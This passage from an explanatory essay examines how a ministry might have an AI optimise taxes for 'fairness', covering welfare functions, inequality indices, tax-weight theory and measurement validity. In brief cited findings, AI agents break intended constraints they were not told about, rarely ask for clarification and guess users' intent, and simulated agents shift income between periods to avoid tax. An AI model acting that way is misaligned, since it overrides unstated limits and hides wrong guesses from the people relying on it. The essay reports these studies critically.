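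The scale of an index can matter just as much. The ordinary Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 when there are only two people, so the calculation above rescaled it, a detail most officials would leave to a technician. Without the rescaling, equality is 1 − 0.4s, and the tax that maximizes equality times output drops from 37.5% to zero.

Approximation can also hide a choice. For difficult problems, programs often return a policy whose score is close to the best possible one. In the two-worker economy, the sum of utilities equals 5 − 5t², so every tax from 0 to 22% scores within 5% of the maximum. As the tax rises from 0 to 22%, the low-wage worker's utility more than doubles, from 0.50 to 1.17, while the high-wage worker's falls from 4.50 to 3.58. A program that is accurate to within 5% could return any tax in that range. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert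 and Nissenbaum (2023) trace such choices through every stage of an optimisation project, including what to measure, which options to allow and how to simplify the problem. They note that people who train machine-learning models sometimes choose a measure of error because it is easy to compute.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on the test data. They trained models for tasks such as medical imaging and predicting patients' risks, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). The models scored about the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to imitate real use.

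This closely resembles the tax problem, because in both cases several candidates meet the stated criterion and an arbitrary factor determines which one is chosen. A hospital can test which of its models works on patients from another clinic and add that test to its criteria, but no similar test would show whether a tax of 27% is fairer than one of 44%.

Errors can also pass unnoticed when nobody has said exactly what a fair result should look like. FairDICE is an algorithm that learns from recorded decisions how to balance several goals fairly. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to replicate its results and found that, for one class of tasks, a mistake in the code made the program ignore the weights that were supposed to make it fair and imitate the recorded decisions instead. The original researchers later confirmed the mistake, which they had missed because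 the program's behaviour looked sensible. If a ministry trained such a program on past tax decisions, it would be treating whatever earlier governments had done as fair.

### What language models do with a vague goal

When "fair" is left undefined, a language model's tendency to interpret the word in certain ways can also determine its meaning. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one of their examples, two people share three goods. The most equal division gives each person goods worth 35 to them, the best division for the worse-off person gives them 45 and 65, and the division with the largest total gives them 80 and 40.

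People who faced such problems often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did, and more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, even if the results were very unequal. But when the researchers offered a menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. The meaning of "fair" therefore changed with the format of the question, which is worrying for a ministry. When the instructions didn't mention fairness, the models maximised the total. Newer models may well behave differently.

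A model could ask what the user means by "fair". *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked to look for ambiguity. But when asked the questions directly, they nearly always just answered, and the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

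Newer systems ask for clarification somewhat more often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from users' requests to three AI agents that search the web and write long reports. When all the important details were missing, an agent based on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and the other two asked in at most 2%. When only the user's preferences were missing, such as the criteria for judging an answer, no agent asked in more than about 2% of runs. That may often have been reasonable, since the reports usually became only slightly worse. But an official reading a report would struggle to notice a wrong guess. In the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as before, even when the report answered a different question from the one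 the user meant.

An agent can also finish its task while breaking rules that nobody told it about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20,160 times on 48 tasks, with and without gaps in the instructions. Vague or missing goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Vague or missing constraints reduced it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the intended constraints fell by 73 points. An agent designing taxes could fail in the same way if it was not told about the objection to taxing height. How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the software connecting the model to its tools than on the model itself, so a ministry might be asked about fewer of these choices after a purely technical change.

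Models often guess well when the context points to one meaning. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed incomplete building instructions from a cooperative speaker and chose the reading that the context suggested in 89% to 98% of cases. But good results can also come from luck. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents given ambiguous instructions such as "finalize", which could mean saving an order or placing it. In one case, a model chose the safer action without recognising the ambiguity, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

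A model's guesses about unstated requirements can also change without warning. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably met 41% of reasonable requirements that the instructions left out. But when a newer version replaced an older one, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that people could skim. Hadamard's third condition fails here because the ministry could send the same request after a software update and get a tax based on a different idea of fairness.

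The ministry might have a language model write the objective as a formula, but it would have to check the formula carefully. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, had experts examine 6,292 programs that language models had written from verbal descriptions of optimisation problems. Some programs reached the correct optimal value but misrepresented the problem, for example by turning "exactly two" into "at most two". For some models, up to 31% of the programs with the correct value contained such errors. The verbal description may also be at fault. *OptiMind* (2025) reports a standard test problem in which the solver must minimise costs and maximise the area covered, with no rule for trading one against the other. "Make taxes fair and efficient" likewise doesn't specify how much efficiency to give up for fairness.

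Asking the user would reveal the gap, but it takes up the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this trade-off with a simple model. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and the groups have opposite tastes on ten features of a document. On each feature, a user has a 10% chance of departing from their group's taste. Users gain a point for each feature the system gets right and lose a point for each question they answer.

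If the system asks nothing and always guesses the majority's taste, majority users average 9 points and minority users average 1. If it asks everyone about one feature and uses the answer to guess their group, both groups average 7.38 points, because the one question cancels the point they gain on that feature. The average across all users falls only from 7.40 to 7.38. The decision to ask for clarification can therefore depend on an idea of fairness, since someone who wants the highest average would not ask, while someone who cares about the worst-off users would.

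Listing the possible readings of the request may work better than asking a minister which one is meant, since the minister can't answer for everyone who will pay the tax. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to respond to an ambiguous request with several interpretations and an answer for each. For the two-worker economy, such a response would give the best tax as zero if everyone's gains count equally, 27% if the ministry multiplies utilities, and 44% if only the worst-off person counts. The ministry would still have to choose one of these readings, but it would do so knowingly.

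### When any reasonable objective would do

A practical official might reply that we don't need to define fairness precisely, because people make good decisions every day without a precise objective, and perhaps any reasonable definition would lead to roughly the same tax.

Disagreement about fairness sometimes has little effect on the best policy. Diamond and Saez's best top tax rate is nearly the same whether officials value a dollar in a top earner's hands at nothing or at 4 cents of public money, so officials who disagree only about that don't need to settle it. But the disagreement does matter once the ministry also listens to an official who values that dollar at 72 cents.

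The two-worker economy shows that the range is likely to be narrow when people start out nearly equal, so it matters less how much a society cares about equality. With these workers' preferences, the maximin tax is half of 1 − (w1/w2)², where w1 is the lower wage and w2 the higher one. If the wages were 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 3, the maximin tax would be only 9%, while maximizing the sum of utilities would still lead to a tax of zero. Choosing between the two taxes would change neither worker's utility by much more than 2%.

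The range also depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. The two workers respond strongly, with an elasticity of 1, so taxing them greatly reduces what they earn. If their elasticity were 0.25, Diamond and Saez's mid-range figure, and they still earned 1 and 9 without a tax, the maximin tax would rise from 44% to 76%. Maximizing the sum of utilities would still give a tax of zero. So evidence that people barely respond to taxes would settle a factual dispute but make the choice of objective matter more.

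Evidence can also rule out some objectives. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender that combines its own losses and a measure of unfairness into one score. Each weight on fairness gives a different lending policy, and with historical data all of them look efficient. But loans change borrowers' later credit scores. Once the researchers modelled this, some policies with a small weight on fairness were worse than fairer ones on at least one of the two measures and no better on the other. The lender could discard those weights without deciding how much fairness is worth.

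A ministry could test the official's reply by running the optimiser with every objective that its members seriously defend. *SAILOR* (2026) describes a similar procedure for missing numbers in an optimisation problem. The system changes each number, solves the problem again to see how much the solution depends on that number, and uses the result to decide what to ask the user. The same test works for missing formulas, though somebody still has to decide which formulas to test.

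The ministry should compare each person's outcome as well as the tax rates. Suppose it has rejected the sum of utilities and is choosing among the other three objectives that have a best tax. Their best taxes range from 27% to 44%. The low-wage worker's utility is only 10% lower under the worst of these taxes for that worker than under the best, so the choice matters little to them. The high-wage worker's utility is 23% lower at 44% than at 27%, so that worker has good reason to ask which objective the ministry used.

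## Turning many people's welfare into one number

The sum, the product and maximin recommend different taxes in the two-worker economy, but they all belong to a single family of social welfare functions. For two people with utilities u1 and u2, the family is

W = (u1^(1−ρ) + u2^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

Economists call ρ (rho) inequality aversion, and whoever writes the objective has to choose its value. When ρ is 0, W is the sum of utilities. When ρ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use log u1 + log u2 instead, which ranks policies the same way as the product of the utilities. As ρ rises further, the lower of the two utilities matters more, and the ranking approaches maximin.

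### What inequality aversion means

Suppose Ben has half of Anna's utility. A small gain for Ben then counts 2^ρ times as much as the same gain for Anna, so ρ determines how much waste a ministry will accept when it moves welfare from Anna to Ben. At ρ = 1, it would take one unit from Anna if more than half a unit reached Ben, and at ρ = 2, more than a quarter would be enough.

| Inequality aversion (ρ) | Value of a gain to Ben, compared with Anna | Waste the ministry accepts | Best tax in the two-worker economy |
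|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 29% | 19% |
| 1 (product) | 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 35% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 43% |
| No limit (maximin) | no limit | anything short of 100% | 44% |

Most of the change in the tax rate comes at low values of ρ. Two officials who want values of 0 and 1 would set rates 27 percentage points apart, while officials who all want a value of at least 2 would differ by less than 10 points, even if they disagree strongly about the worst-off.

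The family also has a mathematical justification. With at least three people, only formulas of this kind rank policies in a way that meets five conditions: a policy ranks higher if someone gains and no one loses; it doesn't matter who has which level of utility; the ranking varies continuously with people's utilities; people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it; and multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number changes nothing. In these formulas, ρ can't be negative unless the ranking favours inequality.

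Some computer scientists give up the condition about unaffected people. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks people from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off, so a person's weight depends on how many others are worse off. If the weights are 2 for the worse-off worker and 1 for the other, the best tax in the two-worker economy is about 21%.

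In *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) recommend welfare functions as objectives for AI systems, partly because a programmer who writes one has to state how much efficiency to give up for equity. They argue that maximin would be a poor objective for a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, because the total benefit of the loans matters too.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

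To use any of these formulas, the ministry must compare people's utilities, but it can't learn how to do so from their behaviour. Suppose the low-wage worker's utility were twice as large for every combination of spending and hours. They would still choose the same hours at every tax rate, because doubling the value of every option doesn't change which option is best. Even if the ministry observed every choice the two workers made, it couldn't tell which scale was right.

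Doubling the low-wage worker's utility changes the sum to 15s − 9.5s², where s is again the share of earnings that workers keep. The sum is now highest at s = 15/19, so the best tax rises from 0 to 4/19, or about 21%. The product is still highest at a tax of 27%, because doubling one utility doubles the product at every tax rate. Under maximin, the best tax falls from 44% to 41%. At 44% the low-wage worker now appears to be the better off of the two, so lowering the tax raises the smaller utility.

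The product has a different weakness, because it depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to both workers' utilities doesn't change their behaviour or the best tax under the sum or maximin, but it lowers the best tax under the product from 27% to 22%. An official who multiplies utilities therefore has to say what a utility of zero means.

Economists have tried to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves very few acceptable rules for a ministry that uses only people's rankings of the options. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) describes how economists in the 1930s retreated to Pareto efficiency, which gives little guidance on policies that have both winners and losers. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then proposed approving a policy if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do. Cost-benefit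 analysis often applies this test by adding up what people would pay for a policy. Rich people can pay more, so the method gives them more influence and can support moving police from poor neighbourhoods to rich ones.

The zero tax in the two-worker economy comes from the same method, because adding those utilities treats a dollar as equally valuable to both workers. That is also a comparison between people, and many officials would reject it if asked directly. Manski warns that economists sometimes choose welfare functions that justify conclusions they already favour.

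### Harsanyi's case for the sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. It has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The ministry also ranks prospects by the expected value of some score.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the ministry.

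Harsanyi proved that the ministry's score must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Scoring plans by a formula other than the sum of utilities can lead a ministry to reject the plan everyone prefers. For example, one plan gives Anna and Ben a utility of 4 each, and another tosses a coin and gives 9 to the winner and 1 to the loser. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. A ministry that multiplies their utilities in each possible result scores the safe plan 16 and the coin toss 9, whoever wins, so it picks the safe plan. Adding the utilities gives 8 for the safe plan and 10 for the coin toss, which matches what both people prefer.

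Harsanyi also imagined someone choosing a society without knowing which of its members they would be. If they had an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose the society with the highest average utility. In the two-worker economy they would choose a zero tax, which gives them 2.5 on average, over the maximin tax, which gives them 2.0.

Harsanyi's theorem allows any set of weights, so a ministry can't use it to choose between a tax of zero and the 21% tax that comes from counting the low-wage worker double. Amartya Sen and others have also questioned whether the utilities in the formula measure how well people's lives go, since they describe how people choose between risks. An official could accept the theorem and still deny that these utilities measure welfare.

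John Rawls rejected the thought experiment's equal probabilities. He argued that people who didn't know their position in society would protect themselves against the worst position, which leads to a rule like maximin. Rawls applied this rule to goods such as income and wealth, not to utility. He also objected that adding utilities treats many people as if they were one. A person can sensibly accept pain today for a larger benefit tomorrow, but if Ben suffers for Anna's larger benefit, Ben gets nothing in return.

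### Fair chances and fair outcomes

In 1967 Peter Diamond criticized the assumption that the ministry should rank prospects by an expected score. Suppose Anna and Ben want the same indivisible prize equally. The ministry can give it to Anna or toss a coin. Total utility is the same in every case, so both options have the same expected score. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave Ben a chance.

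No formula that scores the final results and then averages the scores is consistent with Diamond's view. If "Anna wins" and "Ben wins" have the same score, their average is that same score.

In code, the disagreement is about the order of two operations. A program can apply the welfare function to each possible result and then average the scores, which gives expected welfare. Or it can average each person's results and then apply the welfare function, which gives the welfare of expected results. The order doesn't affect the sum, but it does affect the other welfare functions in the family. With the product, the coin toss between 9 and 1 scores 9 if the program applies the function first and 25 if it averages first. The safe plan scores 16 either way, so the program chooses the safe plan in the first case and the coin toss in the second.

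Kidney exchanges face this problem because kidneys can't be divided. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) gives an example in which patient 1 can swap with patient 2, or patients 2, 3 and 4 can swap among themselves. Patient 2's donor can give only one kidney, so the hospital can't do both. Let x be the probability that it chooses the three-way swap. Patient 1 then has a 1 − x chance of a transplant, patient 2 is certain to get one, and patients 3 and 4 each have a chance of x.

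| Rule, applied to patients' chances | Probability of the three-way swap | Patient 1's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If a program applied the product or maximin to the actual results instead, every lottery would score zero, because somebody always goes without a kidney. The program then could not rank one lottery above another.

Siddique and colleagues argue that, to guarantee fair treatment, a program has to average each person's possible outcomes before combining welfare across people. Chen and Hooker's mortgage example also averages first, taking an applicant's utility as the average over repaying the loan and defaulting on it. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same order to systems such as taxi fleets. They prove that when the drivers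 are identical, a program can maximise a combination of the platform's reward and the drivers' average reward, as long as it doesn't systematically favour particular drivers. This is convenient for a programmer, but the objective doesn't measure how unequal the drivers' actual earnings turn out to be.

Fair chances probably aren't enough for most people when the ministry is dividing money. Most of the spectators in Almås and colleagues' experiment split the money equally even though a lottery had picked the winner. Averaging first can also lead a ministry to change its mind. Before the coin toss, it would prefer the toss to the safe plan, by 25 to 16. Once Anna had won, the result would score only 9, and the ministry would want to switch to the safe plan if it still could. Someone who cares about fair chances can answer that Ben had his chance and the ministry should keep its word.

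### From a welfare weight to a top tax rate

Tax economists usually work with welfare weights rather than ρ. If they start from a welfare function, a person's weight is the utility that person gets from another dollar, multiplied by the social value of an extra unit of their utility. Under the sum, every unit of utility has the same social value, so a rich person's weight is lower only if they get less utility from another dollar. A higher ρ lowers it further. An official who gives a surgeon's dollar a weight of 0.5 may be making a claim about how much utility surgeons get from another dollar, a value judgement about inequality, or both.

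The formula for the best top tax rate is derived by finding the rate at which a tiny increase stops being worthwhile. Let z be the average income of top earners and z* the income at which the top rate starts. If nobody changed their behaviour, each extra percentage point of tax would collect 1% of z − z* from the average top earner. Society values each dollar collected at g in the top earner's hands and at 1 in the public budget, so it gains 1 − g per dollar.

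Top earners also respond by reporting less income. When the tax rate is t, they keep a share of 1 − t, and one point is a larger fraction of that share when the share is small. Their income falls by that fraction times e times z, and the government loses t of every dollar that disappears. The top earners themselves lose almost nothing more by earning less, since the last dollar they earned was barely worth the effort. At the best rate, the gain equals the loss:

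(1 − g) × (z − z*) = e × z × t / (1 − t)

Dividing both sides by z − z* turns the right side into a × e × t / (1 − t), where a is z / (z − z*). Solving for t gives

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

The number a describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. If incomes above the threshold extend far beyond it, a is close to 1, and a higher rate raises a lot of money compared with the income it discourages people from earning. If most top earners are just above the threshold, a is large and the best rate is lower. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no weight on top earners, raising a from 1.5 to 2 lowers the best rate from 73% to 67%. Diamond and Saez found that a stays close to 1.5 at every threshold above about $300,000 in American tax data for 2005. Above that level, the best rate therefore hardly depends on where the top bracket begins.

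People can agree on a rate while disagreeing about both values and facts, like the two officials who defended 42.5%. If a is 1.5, the best rate is 57% for someone who uses a g of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, and also for someone who uses a g of 0 and an elasticity of 0.5. It is 57% for anyone else for whom 1 − g is twice the elasticity.

The elasticity combines different kinds of behaviour. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) distinguishes between working less, avoiding tax and bargaining less hard for pay. If an executive stops fighting for a bonus that would have come out of colleagues' pay, the executive's income falls but the company produces just as much. A ministry that treated the whole fall as lost output would set the top rate too low.

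### Weights that reflect desert and equal treatment

So far, each weight has depended on how well off a person is. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, propose choosing the weights directly instead of deriving them from a welfare function. They add up people's weighted gains and losses from each small reform that leaves the budget unchanged, and call a tax locally optimal when no such reform has a positive total. The familiar tax formulas still apply, but the weights can reflect facts about people that are unrelated to their utility.

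One of these facts is how much tax someone already pays. If taxes don't change what people earn, maximising the sum of utilities can equalise after-tax incomes completely, as in the earlier example of least total sacrifice. Saez and Stantcheva point out that many people would find this unfair even if it did no economic damage. They suggest a weight that depends on a person's income minus (1 + α) times their tax, and that falls as this amount increases. Here α measures how much more deserving someone becomes by paying tax. At the best tax everyone has the same weight, so this amount must be the same for everyone, and each extra dollar of income has to bring 1/(1 + α) dollars of extra tax. The marginal rate is therefore 100% when α is 0, 50% when α is 1 and 25% when α is 3.

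Weights can also depend on what someone would have done under a different policy. Suppose 20 adults in a village don't work. Fifteen of them can't, and the other five would take jobs if there were no benefits. Saez and Stantcheva call people like these five "free loaders" and consider a society that gives them a weight of zero. If the other fifteen each have a weight of 1.2, the average for all twenty is 0.9 rather than 1.2. Once the average is below 1, the best policy can be to subsidise low-paid work rather than tax it. Evidence about behaviour then affects the weights as well as the costs, because a stronger response to benefits means there are more free loaders.

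A third set of weights deals with the height tax. If a reform would make tall people pay a higher rate than short people, the tall get a weight of 1 and the short a weight of 0. The reform then passes only if it benefits the tall, who are the victims of the unequal treatment.

This flexibility creates a serious problem, because such weights can rank taxes in a circle, as Sher (2024) proved in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*. Sher's example has three equal groups of people, in the East, the Interior and the West, who can't move and have identical abilities. Someone who keeps all of any extra earnings chooses to earn 1, and the effort is as bad for them as losing 0.5. The weights rise with the tax a person pays.

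Under plan A, each person in the East pays a fixed tax of 0.50, each person in the West pays a fixed tax of 0.25, and people in the Interior face a marginal rate of 100%, so they neither earn nor pay anything. Plan B swaps the tax rules for the East and the Interior. A person who earns 1, pays 0.50 in tax and loses 0.50 through effort is exactly as well off as if they had done nothing, so nobody prefers either plan, and both raise the same revenue. Sher also constructs a gradual change in taxes from A to B during which nobody gains or loses, so the two plans must be equally good under the weights.

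Taking 0.01 from each person in the East and giving it to each person in the West turns plan A into A+ and plan B into B+. This reform is bad under A, because people in the East already pay more and have higher weights, but good under B, because people in the East pay nothing. Everyone is indifferent between A+ and B+.

| Plan | East pays | Interior pays | West pays | Verdict of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
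| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | better than A+ |
| A+ | 0.51 | 0 | 0.24 | as good as B+ |
| B+ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 | better than B |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | as good as A |

Taken together, the verdicts in the table imply that plan A is better than itself. An optimiser that followed these weights could go from A+ to A, then to B, then to B+ and back to A+, recording two improvements in each cycle. No objective gives these four plans scores that match all the verdicts.

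Sher's main result is that weights are consistent only if they have a utilitarian structure. For a person of given ability, the weight can depend on how well off that person is, but not on how they came to be that well off. People in the East are equally well off under A and B, so consistent weights would have to be the same for them in both. Weights that meet this condition always come from a sum of some version of people's utilities, so a ministry could have started with an ordinary welfare function. Sher assumes in the proof that receiving extra money doesn't change how much people work, but conjectures that the result holds more generally.

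Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their theory can judge only small changes and can't rank several local optima, though they expect most applications to have just one. Their weights can still help a minister decide whether to raise a threshold by $100, but they are much less suitable for an AI system comparing thousands of very different taxes. Sher shows that the rankings can go in circles even among almost identical taxes.

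### When fairness conflicts with what everyone prefers

A ministry could avoid circular rankings by giving every policy a single score that includes points for fairness. But Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that if such a score depends on anything besides people's utilities, and changes smoothly with the amount of some good such as money, it will sometimes rank one policy above another that everyone prefers.

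To prove this, suppose an official thinks that the East should pay more tax because the money maintains its harbour. Plan A then scores higher than plan B, although everyone is equally well off under both. If plan B also gave everyone a small enough gift, everyone would prefer B, but A would still score higher. The official could avoid this by using fairness only to break ties, but then a cent for each person would outweigh any amount of unfairness.

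The height tax can produce the same conflict. Suppose short people respond so strongly to taxes that raising their rate above 50% reduces revenue, and that the government needs a rate of 60% if it taxes everyone alike. Cutting the rate for short people to 50% would bring in more money, so the government could also cut the rate for tall people. Everyone would gain, although the tall would pay a higher rate than the short. An official who rejects all taxes on height has to reject this reform too, whereas one who uses Saez and Stantcheva's weights would accept it.

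Kaplow and Shavell conclude that policymakers should drop such principles, including rewarding merit, making punishments fit crimes, and treating equals equally in the tax system. Faced with a similar conflict, Sen had earlier concluded that a government shouldn't always do what everyone prefers. The theorem doesn't settle who is right. Many people would probably accept the reform that cuts everyone's taxes, but they might not accept a system that regularly punished the innocent, even if everyone slightly preferred it.

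Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), commenting on the theorem, accept that it holds for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. But they argue that it rules out less than the original paper's title suggests, because a rule might depend only on utilities within each society while using ideas of fairness to decide how to compare utilities in different societies. In their 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell agree but call the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles people actually defend, such as fitting punishments to crimes, depend on more than utility even within a single society.

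In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet use principles of fairness to choose how to measure each person's welfare. One of their methods measures it by the fixed payment that, together with the chance to work at some reference wage, would leave the person exactly as well off as they are now. The ministry can then apply maximin to these payments.

If the ministry uses the same reference wage for both workers in the two-worker economy, each worker's payment is their utility minus the same constant, so the best tax is 44%, as it was under maximin. This suits an official who sees a high wage as good luck. If the ministry instead uses each worker's own wage as the reference, the payment measures how much that worker gains or loses relative to no tax. Any tax gives the high-wage worker a negative payment, so the best tax is zero, as a follower of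 Nozick would want. Both methods produce a consistent ranking, and neither rules out a tax that everyone prefers, because each person's payment rises with their own utility.

The reference wage also determines how the ministry treats people who dislike work. Suppose two people can both earn 1 an hour, but the first finds work twice as tiring as the second. Without taxes, the first has a utility of 0.25 and the second 0.50. With a reference wage of 1, both have a payment of zero, so the ministry leaves them alone. With a reference wage of zero, their payments are 0.25 and 0.50, so the ministry gives money to the first person, who works less. A reference wage of zero seems fairer if that person is ill, and a reference wage of 1 seems fairer if they just prefer leisure.

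Fleurbaey and Maniquet's approach can therefore reflect views about luck, talent and effort, but it can't value equal treatment for its own sake. If each person is equally well off under two taxes, the taxes always get the same score, even if one of them depends on people's height. A ministry that objects to the height tax in principle could exclude it before the search begins. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the ministry would then occasionally have to reject a tax that everyone preferred.

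## Proxy measures of fairness and what optimisation does to them

A social welfare function takes people's utilities as its inputs, but a tax office has only tax returns, payroll data and perhaps a household survey. A ministry that wants an AI to compare taxes therefore has to choose a proxy for how well people are doing and an index that combines everyone's numbers into one score. Officials often leave these choices to statisticians, even though they can reverse who gains and who loses money under the tax that scores best.

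### Choosing what to count

Suppose Rosa is retired with a pension of $20,000 a year, owns a house and savings worth $800,000, and spends $45,000 a year. Her neighbour Omar earns $50,000, spends $40,000, owns nothing and owes $30,000. Omar is better off by income, while Rosa is slightly better off by spending and far better off by wealth. An optimiser designed to narrow the gap between them will move money from Omar to Rosa if it measures income, but from Rosa to Omar if it measures spending or wealth.

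The main reason to use income as a proxy is that tax offices know more about it than about spending or wealth. Spending probably tracks living standards better, because people save in good years and borrow in bad ones, but governments learn about it mostly from surveys. Wealth shows how well someone could cope with losing a job, but some assets, such as a family business, are hard to value until someone buys them.

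The ministry also has to decide how to compare the incomes of households of different sizes. A family of four with $60,000 has $15,000 per person, which is less than a single person with $24,000. But the family needs only one kitchen and one heating system. A common convention is to divide a household's income by the square root of its size, which gives the family $30,000, more than the single person has. Both methods assume that people in a household share income equally, and tax returns don't record whether they do.

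Measured inequality also depends on the period over which income is counted. If one freelancer earns $80,000 in even years and nothing in odd years, and another does the reverse, their Gini coefficient is 0.5 in any single year, the highest possible for two people, but zero over two years. A yearly tax of 0% on the first $20,000 and 40% above it takes $24,000 from each of them every two years, but only $16,000 from someone with the same average income who earns a steady $40,000 a year. People can also shift income between periods to pay less tax, as simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to do.

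Even the day a period starts can affect the result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a problem that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up each claimant's wages over monthly periods counted from the date of their claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system then calculated their benefit as if they earned £2,000 a month.

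### Two income distributions and four verdicts

Once the ministry has everyone's incomes, it needs an index. Suppose one tax leaves three people with incomes of 2, 5 and 5, and another leaves them with 3, 3 and 6. The total is 12 in both cases.

| Measure of inequality | (2, 5, 5) | (3, 3, 6) | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.17 | tie |
| Top person's share of income | 42% | 50% | (2, 5, 5) |
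| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | (3, 3, 6) |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | (3, 3, 6) |

The tie comes from weights implicit in the Gini coefficient. When three people share a fixed total, ranking distributions by the Gini is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of incomes, with a weight of 5 for the poorest person, 3 for the middle one and 1 for the richest. Moving from (2, 5, 5) to (3, 3, 6) gives the poorest person 1 more, which adds 5 to the sum. It also takes 2 from the middle person, which subtracts 6, and gives 1 to the richest, which adds 1, so the sum stays the same. Few people who quote a Gini coefficient could say they chose these weights.

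The Atkinson index makes the weights explicit. It is the share of total income that a society could throw away without losing any welfare if it divided the rest equally. Its user has to choose ε (epsilon), which works like the inequality aversion ρ in a welfare function but applies to incomes instead of utilities. When ε is 1, the index compares distributions by the product of people's incomes. Incomes of 2, 5 and 5 have a product of 50, as do three equal incomes of about 3.68. The average income is 4, so the index is about 8%. For (3, 3, 6) it is about 6%, and that distribution has a lower index than (2, 5, 5) at every positive ε.

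Lorenz curves are another way to compare income distributions. A Lorenz curve shows what share of all income goes to the poorest third of the population, the poorest half, and so on. Under (2, 5, 5) the poorest third gets 17% of the income and the poorest two thirds get 58%. Under (3, 3, 6) the figures are 25% and 50%. The second curve is higher at one third and lower at two thirds, so the curves cross.

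In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson considered welfare functions that add up the value of people's incomes and give less value to extra income as people get richer. He showed that if two distributions have the same total income and one Lorenz curve lies above the other, every such function gives the distribution with the higher curve a higher score. If the curves cross, some of these functions score one distribution higher and some score the other higher.

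For example, suppose each unit of income counts fully up to some ceiling and not at all above it. With a ceiling of 3, perhaps because the ministry cares only about poverty, (2, 5, 5) scores 8 and (3, 3, 6) scores 9. With a ceiling of 5, the scores are 12 and 11, so the ranking reverses. Anyone who picks an index takes a position on how much income counts at different levels, whether they notice it or not. Atkinson designed his index to make that position explicit.

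### Whether a measure captures the idea behind it

Social scientists use the term "construct" for something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or the fairness of a tax. To measure a construct, people have to infer it from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between the construct and its measure, and that computer scientists tend to overlook the mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

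They recommend testing a measure's reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results for similar inputs. A respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on one measure of effectiveness and 96 a year later, which suggests that the measure was mostly measuring something other than effectiveness. Universal Credit's measure of income was also unreliable, because the result depended on the date of the claim.

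Construct validity is the extent to which a measure is a meaningful and useful guide to the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for it into seven kinds and stress that validity is a matter of degree. The last column of this table applies their questions to a ministry that uses the Gini coefficient of reported after-tax income to measure how fair a tax is.

| Kind of validity | Question | The Gini as a measure of fair taxation |
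|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A tax that makes everyone equally poor gets a perfect score |
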